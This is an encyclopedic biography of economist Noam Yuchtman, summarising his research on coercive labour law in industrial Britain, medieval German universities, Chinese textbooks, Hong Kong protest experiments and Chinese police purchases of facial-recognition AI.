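# Noam Yuchtman: his career and research, from economic history to AI and autocracy

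## Training, academic posts and early work in economic history

Noam Yuchtman is an economist who works on political economy, the study of how political power and economic outcomes shape each other. He holds the Hayek chair of Political Economy at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). His papers cover medieval German markets, Victorian labour law, schooling in China, street protest in Hong Kong and the Chinese facial-recognition industry. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) mostly know him for "AI-tocracy", a 2023 paper with Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and David Y. Yang. It describes a cycle in which AI strengthens an autocratic regime and the regime's purchases of AI advance the technology.

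### Posts and affiliations

Yuchtman received a BA in economics from Williams College in Massachusetts in 2005 and a PhD in economics from Harvard in 2010. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists his doctoral advisers as Lawrence F. Katz and Andrei Shleifer. He later worked with Katz, David Deming and Claudia Goldin on studies of online learning and the value of a college credential to job seekers.

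Yuchtman went from Harvard to the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was an assistant professor from 2010 and an associate professor from 2016. He joined the LSE as a professor in 2019 on a Global Professorship from the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. He dates the end of his Berkeley post to 2020 in his *Curriculum Vitæ*, so the two jobs overlapped.

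In 2023 he took leave from the LSE to become Drummond Professor of Political Economy at Oxford, a chair that comes with a fellowship at All Souls College. He held it for two years, and All Souls College's *Professor Noam Yuchtman* lists him as a Quondam (former) Fellow since 2025. The British Academy elected him a Fellow in 2026, and its entry, *Professor Noam Yuchtman FBA*, gives his current post as the Hayek chair in the LSE's Department of Management. One University of Oxford page still lists him as Drummond Professor, and the LSE's profile, *Professor Noam Yuchtman*, still gives his earlier title there, Professor of Managerial Economics and Strategy.

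Yuchtman has also belonged to two research networks, which circulate economists' papers long before journals publish them. He was a faculty research fellow of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network, from 2011 to 2017 and a research associate from 2017 to 2020. He has been a research fellow of its European counterpart, the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), since 2019, in the programmes on economic history, public economics and development economics. He became an associate editor of the *Review of Economic Studies*, a leading economics journal, in 2019 and has been a managing editor since 2022. He was president of the Association for Comparative Economic Studies from 2022 to 2024.

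### The methods

Most of Yuchtman's studies test whether one thing caused another where a simple comparison would mislead. For example, towns with universities could be richer because universities make towns rich or because rich towns attract universities.

One way around this problem is to use a natural experiment, a real-world event that exposes some people or places to a change and not others, almost at random. The researcher then compares the two groups before and after the event. If they were already diverging, the researcher may attribute to the event a gap that would have opened anyway, so papers of this kind devote many pages to what happened beforehand.

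In a field experiment, researchers themselves randomly assign a treatment, such as a piece of information or a small payment, to people in their ordinary lives. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways. Researchers can't use this method to study events they can't assign, such as a split in the Church.

An instrumental variable is an outside influence, such as the weather, that researchers use to isolate the part of a cause that is unrelated to confounding factors. Suppose a researcher wants to know how protests affect a local outcome. Towns with many protests differ from quiet towns in many ways, but rain keeps people at home in both. In an invented example, if a rainy day cuts turnout by 100 people and the outcome falls by 5 units, the implied effect is 5 divided by 100, or 0.05 units per protester. The calculation works only if rain affects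 the outcome solely through turnout, which data can rarely prove.

The standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies, and economists use it to put effects on a common scale. If a treatment raises people's trust in government by 0.2 standard deviations, and trust follows the usual bell curve, someone in the middle moves up to about the 58th percentile. The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate. As a rule of thumb, an estimate less than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

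### Prosecuting workers in industrial Britain

Until 1875, British workers who quit before their contracts ended were committing a crime, punishable by a fine or prison under Master and Servant law. Yuchtman began studying this law with the economist Suresh Naidu while he was a doctoral student. Their 2009 draft, *How Green Was My Valley?*, traces the offence back to 1351. The finished article, *Coercive contract enforcement*, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2013 and examines why employers prosecuted workers and how the threat of prosecution affected wages.

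The paper's theory treats the job as a kind of insurance. A mill owner offers a wage that barely moves between good years and bad, so the worker gives up some pay in the good years in return for protection in the bad ones. In a boom, however, other mills pay more, which gives the worker a strong reason to leave. If workers left in every boom, the owner could not recover what the steady wage costs him in a slump, and would have no reason to offer it. Prison, or the threat of it, holds workers to the contract. Some still leave and some employers take them to court, so the model predicts a small but steady number of prosecutions that rises when business is good.

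To test this, Naidu and Yuchtman needed changes in the demand for labour that were unrelated to local courts or disputes, so they used changes in the prices of what industries sold. When the price of iron rises, for example, ironmasters want more workers. Prosecutions rose with such increases in demand in textiles, iron and coal. The second test used Parliament's abolition of the criminal penalties. Afterwards, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and wages also began to follow the demand for labour more closely. Both changes fit the idea that workers had earned lower but steadier pay under the old law.

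They don't quite settle whether the workers got a fair trade. A law that trapped people in their jobs without offering insurance could also have held wages down and kept them from rising in a boom. Either way, the state's power to punish enforced private contracts in the world's first industrial economy. This is very different from the usual picture of free markets and limited government, and Yuchtman returned to the theme. The British Academy's *Professor Noam Yuchtman*, which describes the project behind his Global Professorship, lists Industrial Revolution Britain alongside post-Mao China as a place where coercive states and private firms grew together.

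Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced every regression table in the article and then reran the analysis in other reasonable ways. The results held in half of these checks, and the test statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from noise, were on average 74% as large as in the original.

Two of the checks cast doubt on the result. One compared Master and Servant cases with other kinds of prosecution, in case booms increased prosecutions of every kind. The other removed whatever all the places in a region had in common in a given year. This second test is demanding, since coal and iron cluster by region and much of what the original analysis picked up was regional booms. But the first bears directly on the central argument, so the link between booms and this particular offence is less certain than the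 2013 article suggests.

### Universities and markets in medieval Germany

Yuchtman's other early project began his longest collaboration, with Davide Cantoni, an economic historian at the University of Munich. Their paper *Medieval Universities, Legal Institutions, and the Commercial Revolution* came out in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014, but they had a draft under the same title in 2009, before Yuchtman had his doctorate. European trade and towns grew enormously between about 900 and 1500, during the Commercial Revolution, and Europe's first universities date from the same centuries. Historians have long asked whether the universities contributed to this growth or merely resulted from it.

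The natural experiment is the papal schism of 1378, when the Church split between a pope in Rome and a rival in Avignon. Germany had no university before 1386, and Germans who wanted a degree went to Paris, Bologna or Prague. France backed Avignon and most German lands backed Rome. In the early 1380s the French universities turned hostile to Germans, and scholars went home. The Roman pope had tightly restricted new universities for fear of heresy, but he had now lost Paris and wanted competitors to it. Heidelberg opened in 1386, Cologne in 1388 and Erfurt in 1392. For the median German city, the nearest university was now about 200 km closer.

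Matriculation records show that an average of 170 Germans a year enrolled at universities between 1366 and 1385, all of them abroad. In the two decades after 1386, the average rose to 527 a year, 400 of them at the three new universities.

To measure economic activity, Cantoni and Yuchtman used a German reference work on the history of towns to record when each of 2,256 cities received the right to hold a market. Such a grant might not have led to an actual market, so they checked the 63 cities that received one between 1386 and 1406 and found that 60 still had a working market in 1936. They also found notable construction in 38 of the 80 cities that gained a market or a city charter in those years, compared with 23 of 80 randomly chosen others, even though they counted construction over a longer period for the comparison cities.

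The statistical model is simple enough to write down. For the 20 years on either side of 1386, it fits

markets per year = β₀ + β₁ × Year + β₂ × Post + β₃ × (Year × Post)

where Year counts from 1386 and Post is 1 after that date and 0 before. β₁ is the trend before the universities, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Trained people build up slowly, so a real effect ought to appear in β₃ and leave β₂ near zero.

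Before 1386, the number of new markets a year per 1,000 cities had been falling by 0.061 each year. The trend then shifted upward by 0.151, which took the rate from 1.2 in 1386 to just over 3 by 1406. Cantoni and Yuchtman estimate a gain of around 40 markets if the rate would otherwise have stayed flat, and nearly 70 if it would have kept falling. Either figure is large relative to the 102 markets that opened in the whole period.

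A general upswing in the German economy could produce the same pattern, which is why geography matters so much here. Cantoni and Yuchtman estimated the change in trend separately for different groups of cities:

| Cities in the sample | Change in trend after 1386 (β₃) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.151 | 0.073 |
| University distance fell by more than the median | 0.287 | 0.084 |
| University distance fell by less than the median | 0.015 | 0.097 |
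| More than 50 km from a new university | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| More than 20 km from the Rhine | 0.108 | 0.079 |
| West of the Elbe | 0.197 | 0.089 |

The key comparison is between the second and third rows. Market establishment rose sharply in places that became much closer to a university and barely changed in those that did not. In a year-by-year analysis of the cities, Cantoni and Yuchtman found no sign that the two groups were on different paths before 1386. They also reran the test with other break years between 1376 and 1396, and the effect was strongest close to the true date. The schism also affected England and Italy, but they gained no universities from it and had no such change.

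In the lower rows, the estimate stays positive when cities near the new universities or near the Rhine are excluded, but it is smaller and the standard errors are too large to rule out chance. The city-by-city analysis gives somewhat stronger results on the same samples, though they are significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. It is also odd that markets responded in 1386 itself, when Heidelberg had barely opened. Cantoni and Yuchtman's explanation, which is plausible but hard to check, is that many medieval students stayed only briefly and some arrived with half their studies already completed.

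They argue that universities helped create markets by training people in law. Medieval universities taught Roman and canon law, and their students went on to staff courts, draft town regulations and advise princes. A lord who granted a market right had to protect merchants on the road and provide a court for their disputes, so he needed people who knew some law. The evidence for this explanation is historical rather than statistical, and draws on the careers of individual jurists. The enrolment records show where students came from but not what they studied, so they can't be used to distinguish the lawyers from the theologians.

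The legal argument also put Yuchtman slightly at odds with Shleifer, one of his advisers, who had argued in 1991 with Kevin Murphy and Robert Vishny that a surplus of lawyers is bad for growth. Cantoni and Yuchtman reply that this holds for modern economies, which grow through new technology and need engineers, but that fourteenth-century Germany grew through trade, and traders lacked confidence that contracts would be upheld.

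If they are right, what a university teaches can matter as much as how many people attend. Cantoni and Yuchtman took up that idea in a 2013 article on the political economy of educational content. By 2014 they had a working paper with Yuyu Chen, David Y. Yang and Y. Jane Zhang, "Curriculum and Ideology", about the Chinese government's rewriting of high school textbooks.

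## Studies of ideology in China and protest in Hong Kong

The textbook paper was the first that Yuchtman and Cantoni wrote with David Y. Yang, then at Stanford, who has since worked with Yuchtman on AI. Another co-author, Y. Jane Zhang, was then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and the four went on to study protest among its students. In both mainland China and Hong Kong, they mostly had to ask people what they believed or had done, and people under an authoritarian government may have good reasons not to answer truthfully.

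### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, every Chinese province except Shanghai introduced a new high school curriculum with new politics textbooks. The government openly meant these books to shape students' beliefs. The chair of the committee that rewrote them said they would "influence an entire generation of young people". Students read that citizens should vote and take part in politics, but in an "orderly" way under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, and that markets left to themselves cause waste, instability and inequality. The word "democracy" appeared 282 times in the new books, up from 11, and "election" 120 times, up from 2. Mentions of "market economy" fell from 208 to 67, although the new books were about a fifth longer.

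The rollout of the new textbooks created a natural experiment. Four provinces switched in 2004 and the last five in 2010, and each gave the new books only to students just starting high school. Two students from the same province who started high school one year apart could therefore spend three years with different books and prepare for different college entrance exams.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used an online survey from 2013 of 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University, 1,335 of whom had studied the new curriculum. Their model is

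attitude = cohort effect + province effect + β × New

where New is 1 for students who had the new books and 0 for the rest. The cohort effect absorbs whatever students of the same year share across the country, and the province effect absorbs lasting differences between provinces. In an invented example, suppose that trust in officials is 0.1 points higher among 2008 entrants than among 2007 entrants in a province that used the same books in both years, and 0.3 points higher in a province that switched in 2008. The estimate of β would be 0.2.

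Richer provinces tended to switch to the new textbooks first, so the timing was not random. This would bias the comparison only if something else changed attitudes just as abruptly between one year's entrants and the next. Students who started high school two or more years before the switch had much the same attitudes as the last group to use the old textbooks, so there is little sign that attitudes were already changing.

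The table gives the main effects in standard deviations. A positive number means a move towards the message of the new books.

| Outcome | Effect of the new curriculum | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Seeing officials as civic-minded and bribery as less common | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Seeing China as democratic | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Doubts about unrestricted democracy | 0.16 | 0.09 |
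| Scepticism about free markets | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Political participation | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Students' views of government and markets changed most. Trust in local government rose by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and the share of students who did not rank a market economy above every other system rose by about 9 percentage points. Their sense of identity hardly changed, and concern for the environment, if anything, fell. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another government goal.

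They also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the percentage of people who came to hold a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across the questions was 8%, compared with 3–8% in an earlier study of Fox News. However, unlike television viewers, who can change the channel, these students had to study the books for a decisive exam.

The students may only have learnt what to say. However, about 65% of them rated their trust in local government at 3 or below, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to please the authorities. The new books also had no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-governmental bodies, so students had not just become more agreeable. Neither check can fully separate a change in belief from a change in what students felt they could say.

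The sample is another weakness. Only 18.6% of Peking University's undergraduates answered the survey, so the researchers later sent recruiters to the dormitories with a paper version, and 347 of the 446 students they approached completed it. The effects had the same sign as in the first survey for eight of twelve outcomes, but the results for political behaviour and doubts about democracy were quite different. Peking University students are also unusual. They learn textbooks exceptionally well, which could make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for liberal views, which could make them harder to persuade.

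The statistical evidence is strongest for trust, but even that is less certain than it appears in the table. If the books had no effect, the probability of an estimate this large for trust would be 0.6% by the original calculation, but about 6% by a stricter one that allows for anything students from the same province have in common. When the researchers let each province follow its own trend, the effect on trust barely changed, but the effect on seeing China as democratic fell to 0.12, too small to rule out chance.

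It is less clear whether more trust leads to less dissent. Cantoni and colleagues found no detectable change in the students' own political activity, but most students had had few chances to vote, let alone protest. They therefore turned to the Asian Barometer, a survey of the wider public. Among educated people in mainland China, those with one standard deviation more trust in local officials were 2 percentage points less likely to have attended a demonstration, when only about 3% had attended one. This is a correlation, and the same reasons for disliking local officials may lead people both to distrust them and to protest.

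### Strategic substitutes in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's government met open resistance when it proposed a compulsory "moral and national curriculum" for political education. Up to 400,000 people marched in 2012, and the government soon withdrew the plan. The march was one of those held every July 1, the anniversary of the city's return from Britain to China in 1997. Turnout ranged from under 20,000 to around half a million, and large marches sometimes won concessions.

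Turnout at a march therefore depends partly on what people expect others to do. Economists call people's decisions strategic complements if hearing that many others will march makes someone more likely to go, and strategic substitutes if it makes them less likely.

Suppose a student thinks a march needs 50,000 people to win a concession, and she rates the downside of going, in time, heat and risk of arrest, at 4 points. If she expects 45,000 others, she might value her own contribution at 6 points, so she plans to go, for a net gain of 2 points. Then she hears that 70,000 are coming. She now expects the march to succeed without her and values her contribution at perhaps 1 point, so she stays at home to avoid a net loss of 3. Another student gets 3 points from taking part whatever the size of the march, but a bigger crowd makes her safer and reduces the downside from 4 points to 1. She therefore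 skips the small march and joins the large one.

The first student is free-riding, a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. More recent theorists mostly assumed that protesters resemble the second student, because crowds protect their members, large protests are more likely to succeed, and people enjoy being part of a success. According to a 2016 review, strategic complementarity "characterizes mass protests".

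In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this with a field experiment around the march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, HKUST students said whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the other students in the study planned to. They earned a HK$10 bonus if their guess was within 2 percentage points. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. Two weeks later, they asked all the students whether they had marched. The final sample was 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong.

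For a student who had guessed 5%, the figure of 17% meant a bigger crowd than expected. For one who had guessed 40%, it meant a smaller one. Averaged together, their reactions could cancel out, so the researchers analysed low and high guessers separately. Their percentages and group sizes imply these numbers of marchers:

| Student's guess | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
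| Below 17% | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) |

The information raised low guessers' expectations of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points, and fewer of them marched. It lowered high guessers' expectations by about 9.5 points, and more of them marched. Both results suggest that students' decisions to protest were strategic substitutes. Using the randomly assigned information as an instrumental variable, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout among fellow students reduced a student's own chance of going by about half a point. They warn against taking this figure literally, because the information also changed some students' guesses about the crowd as a whole.

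Only 37 students in the experiment marched, and the largest contrast is between 18 marchers and 1. The researchers reassigned the students to imaginary treatment groups 10,000 times and rarely got such large differences, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the drop among low guessers would not be convincing by itself.

The students reported their own attendance, which the researchers could not check. The researchers did use a list experiment to test whether students would admit to sensitive opinions. Some students said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which concealed their answer to each one, and the researchers compared the support this implied for a statement with the answers to a direct question. When asked directly, 46.5% of students supported Hong Kong's independence, and support was not significantly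 different with the list. Support for political violence was 22% when students were asked directly and 17 percentage points higher with the list. Students evidently answered more candidly about violence when their answers were concealed, but they probably had no need to hide attending a legal, peaceful march. Any wish to please the researchers should also have worked against the study's main result, since hearing that a march is popular sounds like encouragement to go.

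Cantoni and colleagues offer several explanations but could not establish which was correct. Generous students marched more often, as one would expect if a large turnout benefits the whole movement and some people stay home once they think it has enough support. Students also thought the police were more likely to crack down on a large march. Someone who wants to show friends how committed she is may also gain more by joining a small march.

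Other studies have found that people draw each other into protest. Participation by classmates increased turnout in Chile, as did an online social network in Russia and mobile phones in Africa. Cantoni and colleagues argue that these influences also give people information about when and where to go and what is happening in the country, whereas their experiment changed only expectations about turnout. They expect people to be less likely to protest when they think others will, as in Hong Kong, in long movements under governments that tolerate small marches. They expect the opposite in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail.

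### Why people march again

Protest movements that last for years need people to keep taking part. Those who marched last year are more likely to march this year, but that may only be because they held stronger views to begin with. To test whether marching itself makes people more likely to march again, the researchers had to get some students who would otherwise have stayed at home to attend a march.

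In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues offered randomly chosen HKUST students HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the crowd at the July 1 march in 2017. The task took about five minutes, but students had to be at the march to do it. To account for any effect of the money itself on later answers, other students were offered a similar sum to estimate crowds in metro stations the following weekend. The students' data from the march gave a crowd estimate of 26,000–37,000, close to that of an independent polling programme, which suggests that they did go and count.

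The experiment also varied how many of a student's classmates got the offer. The researchers divided students into groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and made the offer to 0%, 1%, 50% or 75% of the students in each group. They then followed 849 students until after the next year's march.

The offer raised attendance in 2017 regardless of how many classmates received it. In 2018, with no new payment, it still raised attendance, but only among students in groups where at least half had received the offer.

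Friendship may be part of the explanation. Paid students in the heavily recruited groups made more politically active friends and strengthened more of their existing ties to politically active people. They were also by far the most likely to carry out their plans to march. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that these students' political opinions had changed, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change. Yuchtman told the American Economic Association that organisers who want people committed for the long run "do that through social groups". He later studied the role of universities in social movements.

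This seems to conflict with the 2016 experiment, in which news of a larger turnout discouraged students. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a crowd of strangers makes one's own presence less necessary and perhaps a crackdown more likely, while friends make a march more enjoyable and easier to organise. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. The 2016 study gave students a fact about a large group the day before a march, while the later one changed what a small group did and measured the result a year later.

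Paying students to attend a protest against an authoritarian government also raises an ethical problem. The researchers judged the risk minimal because the marches were legal and had been peaceful in earlier years. Prosecutors charged nobody over the 2017 and 2018 marches, and the experiment changed total turnout by about 0.1%. Still, the students' safety depended on Hong Kong continuing to treat such marches as legal.

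### Who marches

On June 9, 2019, more than a million people marched against a bill that would have let Hong Kong send suspects to mainland China. *The Fundamental Determinants of Protest Participation* (Cantoni, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2022) compares participants in this march with those in much smaller ones, using annual surveys of HKUST students that began in 2016. The samples ranged from 599 to 950 students a year. Between 1.3% and 4.8% of the students surveyed attended the July 1 marches of 2016–2018, and 40.3% attended the June 9 march.

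The surveys measured willingness to take risks, patience, generosity, personality, reasoning ability and family background. Risk tolerance and concern for others best predicted attendance at both small and large marches. Family income and status were only weakly related to attendance. Personality predicted attendance less consistently. Students who were more open to new experiences were more likely to join the small marches but less likely to join the huge one.

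Most of the students who joined the giant march in June 2019 had not marched the year before. Turnout rose most among risk-tolerant, public-spirited students, and these traits predicted attendance two to three times as strongly as before, even after Cantoni and colleagues adjusted for the higher turnout. One might instead expect a march that large to attract more cautious or selfish people, who join once it looks safe or likely to succeed. Cantoni and colleagues take the result as evidence against the idea that mass protests grow by drawing in new types of people who had been hiding their views. That conclusion goes a little too far, since a risk-tolerant student can also keep quiet until the moment seems right.

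These are correlations, and some other factor could explain both the traits and the marching. To check whether the students in this study were a special case, the researchers added questions to a representative survey of Hong Kong residents in 2015. Of the 2,627 people who answered about protest, 6.7% had protested in the previous five years. Risk tolerance and concern for others predicted protest in this group too. The two experiments had no such check, so their evidence still comes only from students at one university.

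The 2019 march also makes the idea of strategic substitutes harder to apply. If expecting a big crowd discourages people from joining, a million people should have been difficult to assemble. The extradition bill may have raised the stakes so much that people went despite expecting a huge turnout, or expectations may work differently once a protest reaches that size. "Protests as Strategic Games" allows for the second possibility, but its 2016 experiment tested only a small march.

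Repeating the experiment in Hong Kong became much harder after July 1, 2020, when a national security law passed in Beijing took effect. Cantoni and colleagues write that the law has significantly restricted both political behaviour and research on that behaviour. By July 2020, Yuchtman and Yang had also begun to study the Chinese state's dealings with AI firms, using procurement records rather than surveys.

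## The turn to AI: government data, facial recognition and unrest in China

For his Global Professorship, Yuchtman planned to study economies that grew while a powerful, often undemocratic state worked closely with private firms. These cases don't fit economists' usual explanation, which traces growth to "inclusive institutions" that limit what rulers can do and give many people access to political and economic power. As the British Academy describes the project, such states have secured resources by military force, opened or protected markets, and kept labour cheap through coercion. Yuchtman planned to build a model in which coercion makes entrepreneurs' skill and capital more productive, and to test it on evidence from several countries.

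In a modern case, the Chinese state buys facial recognition software to watch its citizens, and the private firms that supply it may get more than money in return. Yuchtman studied this exchange with Yang, by then at Harvard, and Martin Beraja, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Andrew Kao, a research assistant on their first paper, co-authored the second, "AI-tocracy", while he was a doctoral student at Harvard. The professorship helped to fund both papers.

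"AI-tocracy" also draws on the earlier studies of protest and ideology. It gives reasons why officials would buy surveillance AI, meaning AI that identifies, tracks or monitors people, after a protest is over. One reason is that people who have protested once are more likely to do so again, for which the paper cites the Hong Kong experiment on repeated marching. The paper also describes three stages of autocratic control: fear of violence, persuasion through propaganda and censorship, and the use of AI to monitor and predict behaviour. It cites the study of Chinese textbooks as one example of persuasion.

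### Police data and commercial software

Developers train facial recognition software on huge numbers of faces, ideally the same faces seen many times from different angles. Few private companies have such footage, but Chinese public security agencies, which include police, domestic security and surveillance bodies, collect it from street cameras.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) examined whether firms that work for these agencies go on to make more commercial products. The article appeared in print in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2023. If a city's police hire a firm to follow suspects from camera to camera, for example, the firm gets access to the video, and perhaps to photographs labelled with names, and trains an algorithm on them. It can then use the same data, or adapt the algorithm, to make software that follows shoppers around a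 store.

A simplified version of their model has two lines:

commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared tools, commercial staff)

government software = G(government data, private data, shared tools, government staff)

Government data here means data that the state holds and a contracted firm may use. A firm can use the same data for both government and commercial products, because using them for one doesn't use them up. But an engineer working on a police system can't write software for shops at the same time. A police contract could therefore increase a firm's commercial output by providing data, or reduce it by occupying staff.

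To find out which, the team began with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Yang told The Harvard Crimson that China's procurement database is often far more comprehensive than those of many developed countries. The researchers matched the contracts to 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and found that 1,095 of them had received 28,023 public security contracts. They used the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's software register to count each firm's new products and major upgrades.

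A police contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, so comparing firms with and without one would not isolate the effect of data. The researchers instead compared firms whose first contracts were all with public security agencies, but in different prefectures, the units of local government below the province. They called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had bought an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person by the time of the contract, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

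Over the next three years, firms with data-scarce contracts produced about 5.8 extra commercial products. Firms with data-rich contracts produced about 1.9 more than that, a difference equal to 20.2% of their earlier output. They also produced 2.9 more government products, a difference of 51.9%, so police work had not crowded out commercial work. The commercial gap was about 1 product after one year and fell to 0.5 after eighteen months, which was too small to rule out chance, before it widened again.

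Firms with data-rich contracts were already older and better funded, but their output had not been growing faster before the contract. The result barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the contract's value and tasks and the prefecture's wealth. To test the role of reputation, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, since a new contract would add less to their reputation, and found that the gap remained.

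This is good evidence that working in heavily monitored places helps firms in some way beyond the size of the payment. The evidence that data explains the benefit is less direct, because the researchers measured cameras and never observed a firm receiving or reusing a video. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang described the reuse of algorithms across government and commercial products as "our speculation".

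### Unrest and police purchases

The first paper left open whether surveillance AI helps an autocratic government stay in control, and whether contracts meant for political control also lead to commercial innovation. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in *AI-tocracy*. They used the same firms and contracts and added data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. The episodes were protests, political demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. The data came from the GDELT Project, which uses software to extract events from news reports worldwide.

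They first examined whether police buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest. They compared each prefecture with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected the whole country in the same quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police AI purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or about 0.7 extra contracts compared with a quarterly average of 1.7. One standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events, while the average prefecture had 2.4, so the estimate describes the response to an exceptionally turbulent quarter.

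Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more surveillance cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of those hires desk jobs. This suggests that the AI changed how police worked and was not bought for show.

Something else, such as a local economic crisis, could still cause both unrest and police spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather as an instrumental variable. They started with 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure called LASSO to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so they also included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. On such a day, a thunderstorm might affect whether people protest in one prefecture but not in another.

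With this instrument, the estimated effect was 0.35–0.38, and adjusting for local income and government revenue made little difference. But the procedure divides the data at random, and the result depends on the division. The median estimate over 100 random divisions was 0.241, which is probably a better guide than the headline figure and is close to the simple estimate of 0.20.

### Whether the technology reduces unrest

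It is harder to tell whether the purchases work. Police buy AI where there is unrest, so a direct comparison could make the technology look as if it caused the unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favours unrest has less effect where police have already bought more AI. Their equation (2) is

Unrestᵢₜ = β₁ AIᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂ Weatherᵢₜ + β₃ (Weatherᵢₜ × AIᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

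where i is the prefecture and t the quarter. AI is the stock of police AI contracts built up by the previous quarter, and Weather is the amount of unrest that the weather model predicts. The terms αₜ and γᵢ absorb national changes over time and lasting differences between prefectures, δₜXᵢ adjusts for local conditions such as GDP, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

In a prefecture with an average AI stock, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by an estimated 0.918 standard deviations (β₂). This effect is smaller by 0.227 for each additional standard deviation of AI stock (β₃), so in a prefecture one standard deviation above the average it is 0.691, or about a quarter less.

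The estimate of β₁ is −0.008, so in average weather a larger AI stock is associated with almost no difference in unrest. The technology seems to matter when conditions favor protest. The weather effect shrank more where police had bought both AI and cameras. One standard deviation more of the two together reduced it by about 60%, while cameras alone did not reduce it.

Beraja described the technology as "effective in chilling unrest" in an interview for Dizikes's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (2023). The evidence is a little weaker than that. The basic estimate of β₃ falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, although it is significant when the researchers adjust for population. More importantly, the AI was not assigned at random, so prefectures that bought a lot of it may have differed in other ways that also kept protest down.

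Beraja and colleagues checked several of these possibilities. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had an effect only a fifth as large, which chance could explain. This counts against the idea that any well-run local government keen on technology has less unrest. Neither past unrest nor the career incentives of local leaders weakened the effect of weather. Adjusting for past police hiring left the main result almost unchanged. These checks rule out the most obvious alternatives, but police who invest in AI may also recruit informants or detain activists more often, and the researchers had no measure of that.

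Censorship is another problem, because the counts of unrest come from the news. If the authorities in some prefectures both bought AI and kept protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. Beraja and colleagues cite earlier research that found Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone. Some scholars argue that such reports help Beijing monitor local officials. The GDELT counts were also close to those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The results were also similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This makes selective censorship less likely, though the last check would not detect censorship if officials suppressed news of all three equally.

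### Software and exports after a contract

Beraja and colleagues then studied the firms. They called a public security contract "politically motivated" if the prefecture had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter, and they acknowledge that they inferred the motive from the timing. They looked only at each firm's first such contract, since later ones might be a reward for good work.

Two years after the contract, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Before the contract, the firms' software output had not been growing faster than that of other firms.

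But firms that win contracts during unrest may have unusual talent or connections, so the researchers also compared them with firms that won contracts from other public bodies, such as banks and hospitals, in prefectures with similar levels of unrest. The table gives the difference in the number of products after two years, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | All software | Commercial software |
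|---|---|---|
| With firms that had no contract | 10.7 (3.7) | 5.1 (2.4) |
| With firms that had other government contracts | 9.8 (3.4) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| With other government contracts, adjusted for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (3.8) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| With other government contracts, same adjustment, unrest predicted from weather | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.6 (0.6) |

The adjustment in the third row cuts both differences by more than half and leaves them too uncertain to rule out chance. Beraja and colleagues reply that it removes too much, because a larger payment is one way a contract helps a firm. That is fair if the aim is to measure the total effect of police contracts, but the drop also suggests that money, or the size of the firm, accounts for a good part of the difference. In the last row, which uses the weather to identify restless prefectures, the smaller differences are statistically significant.

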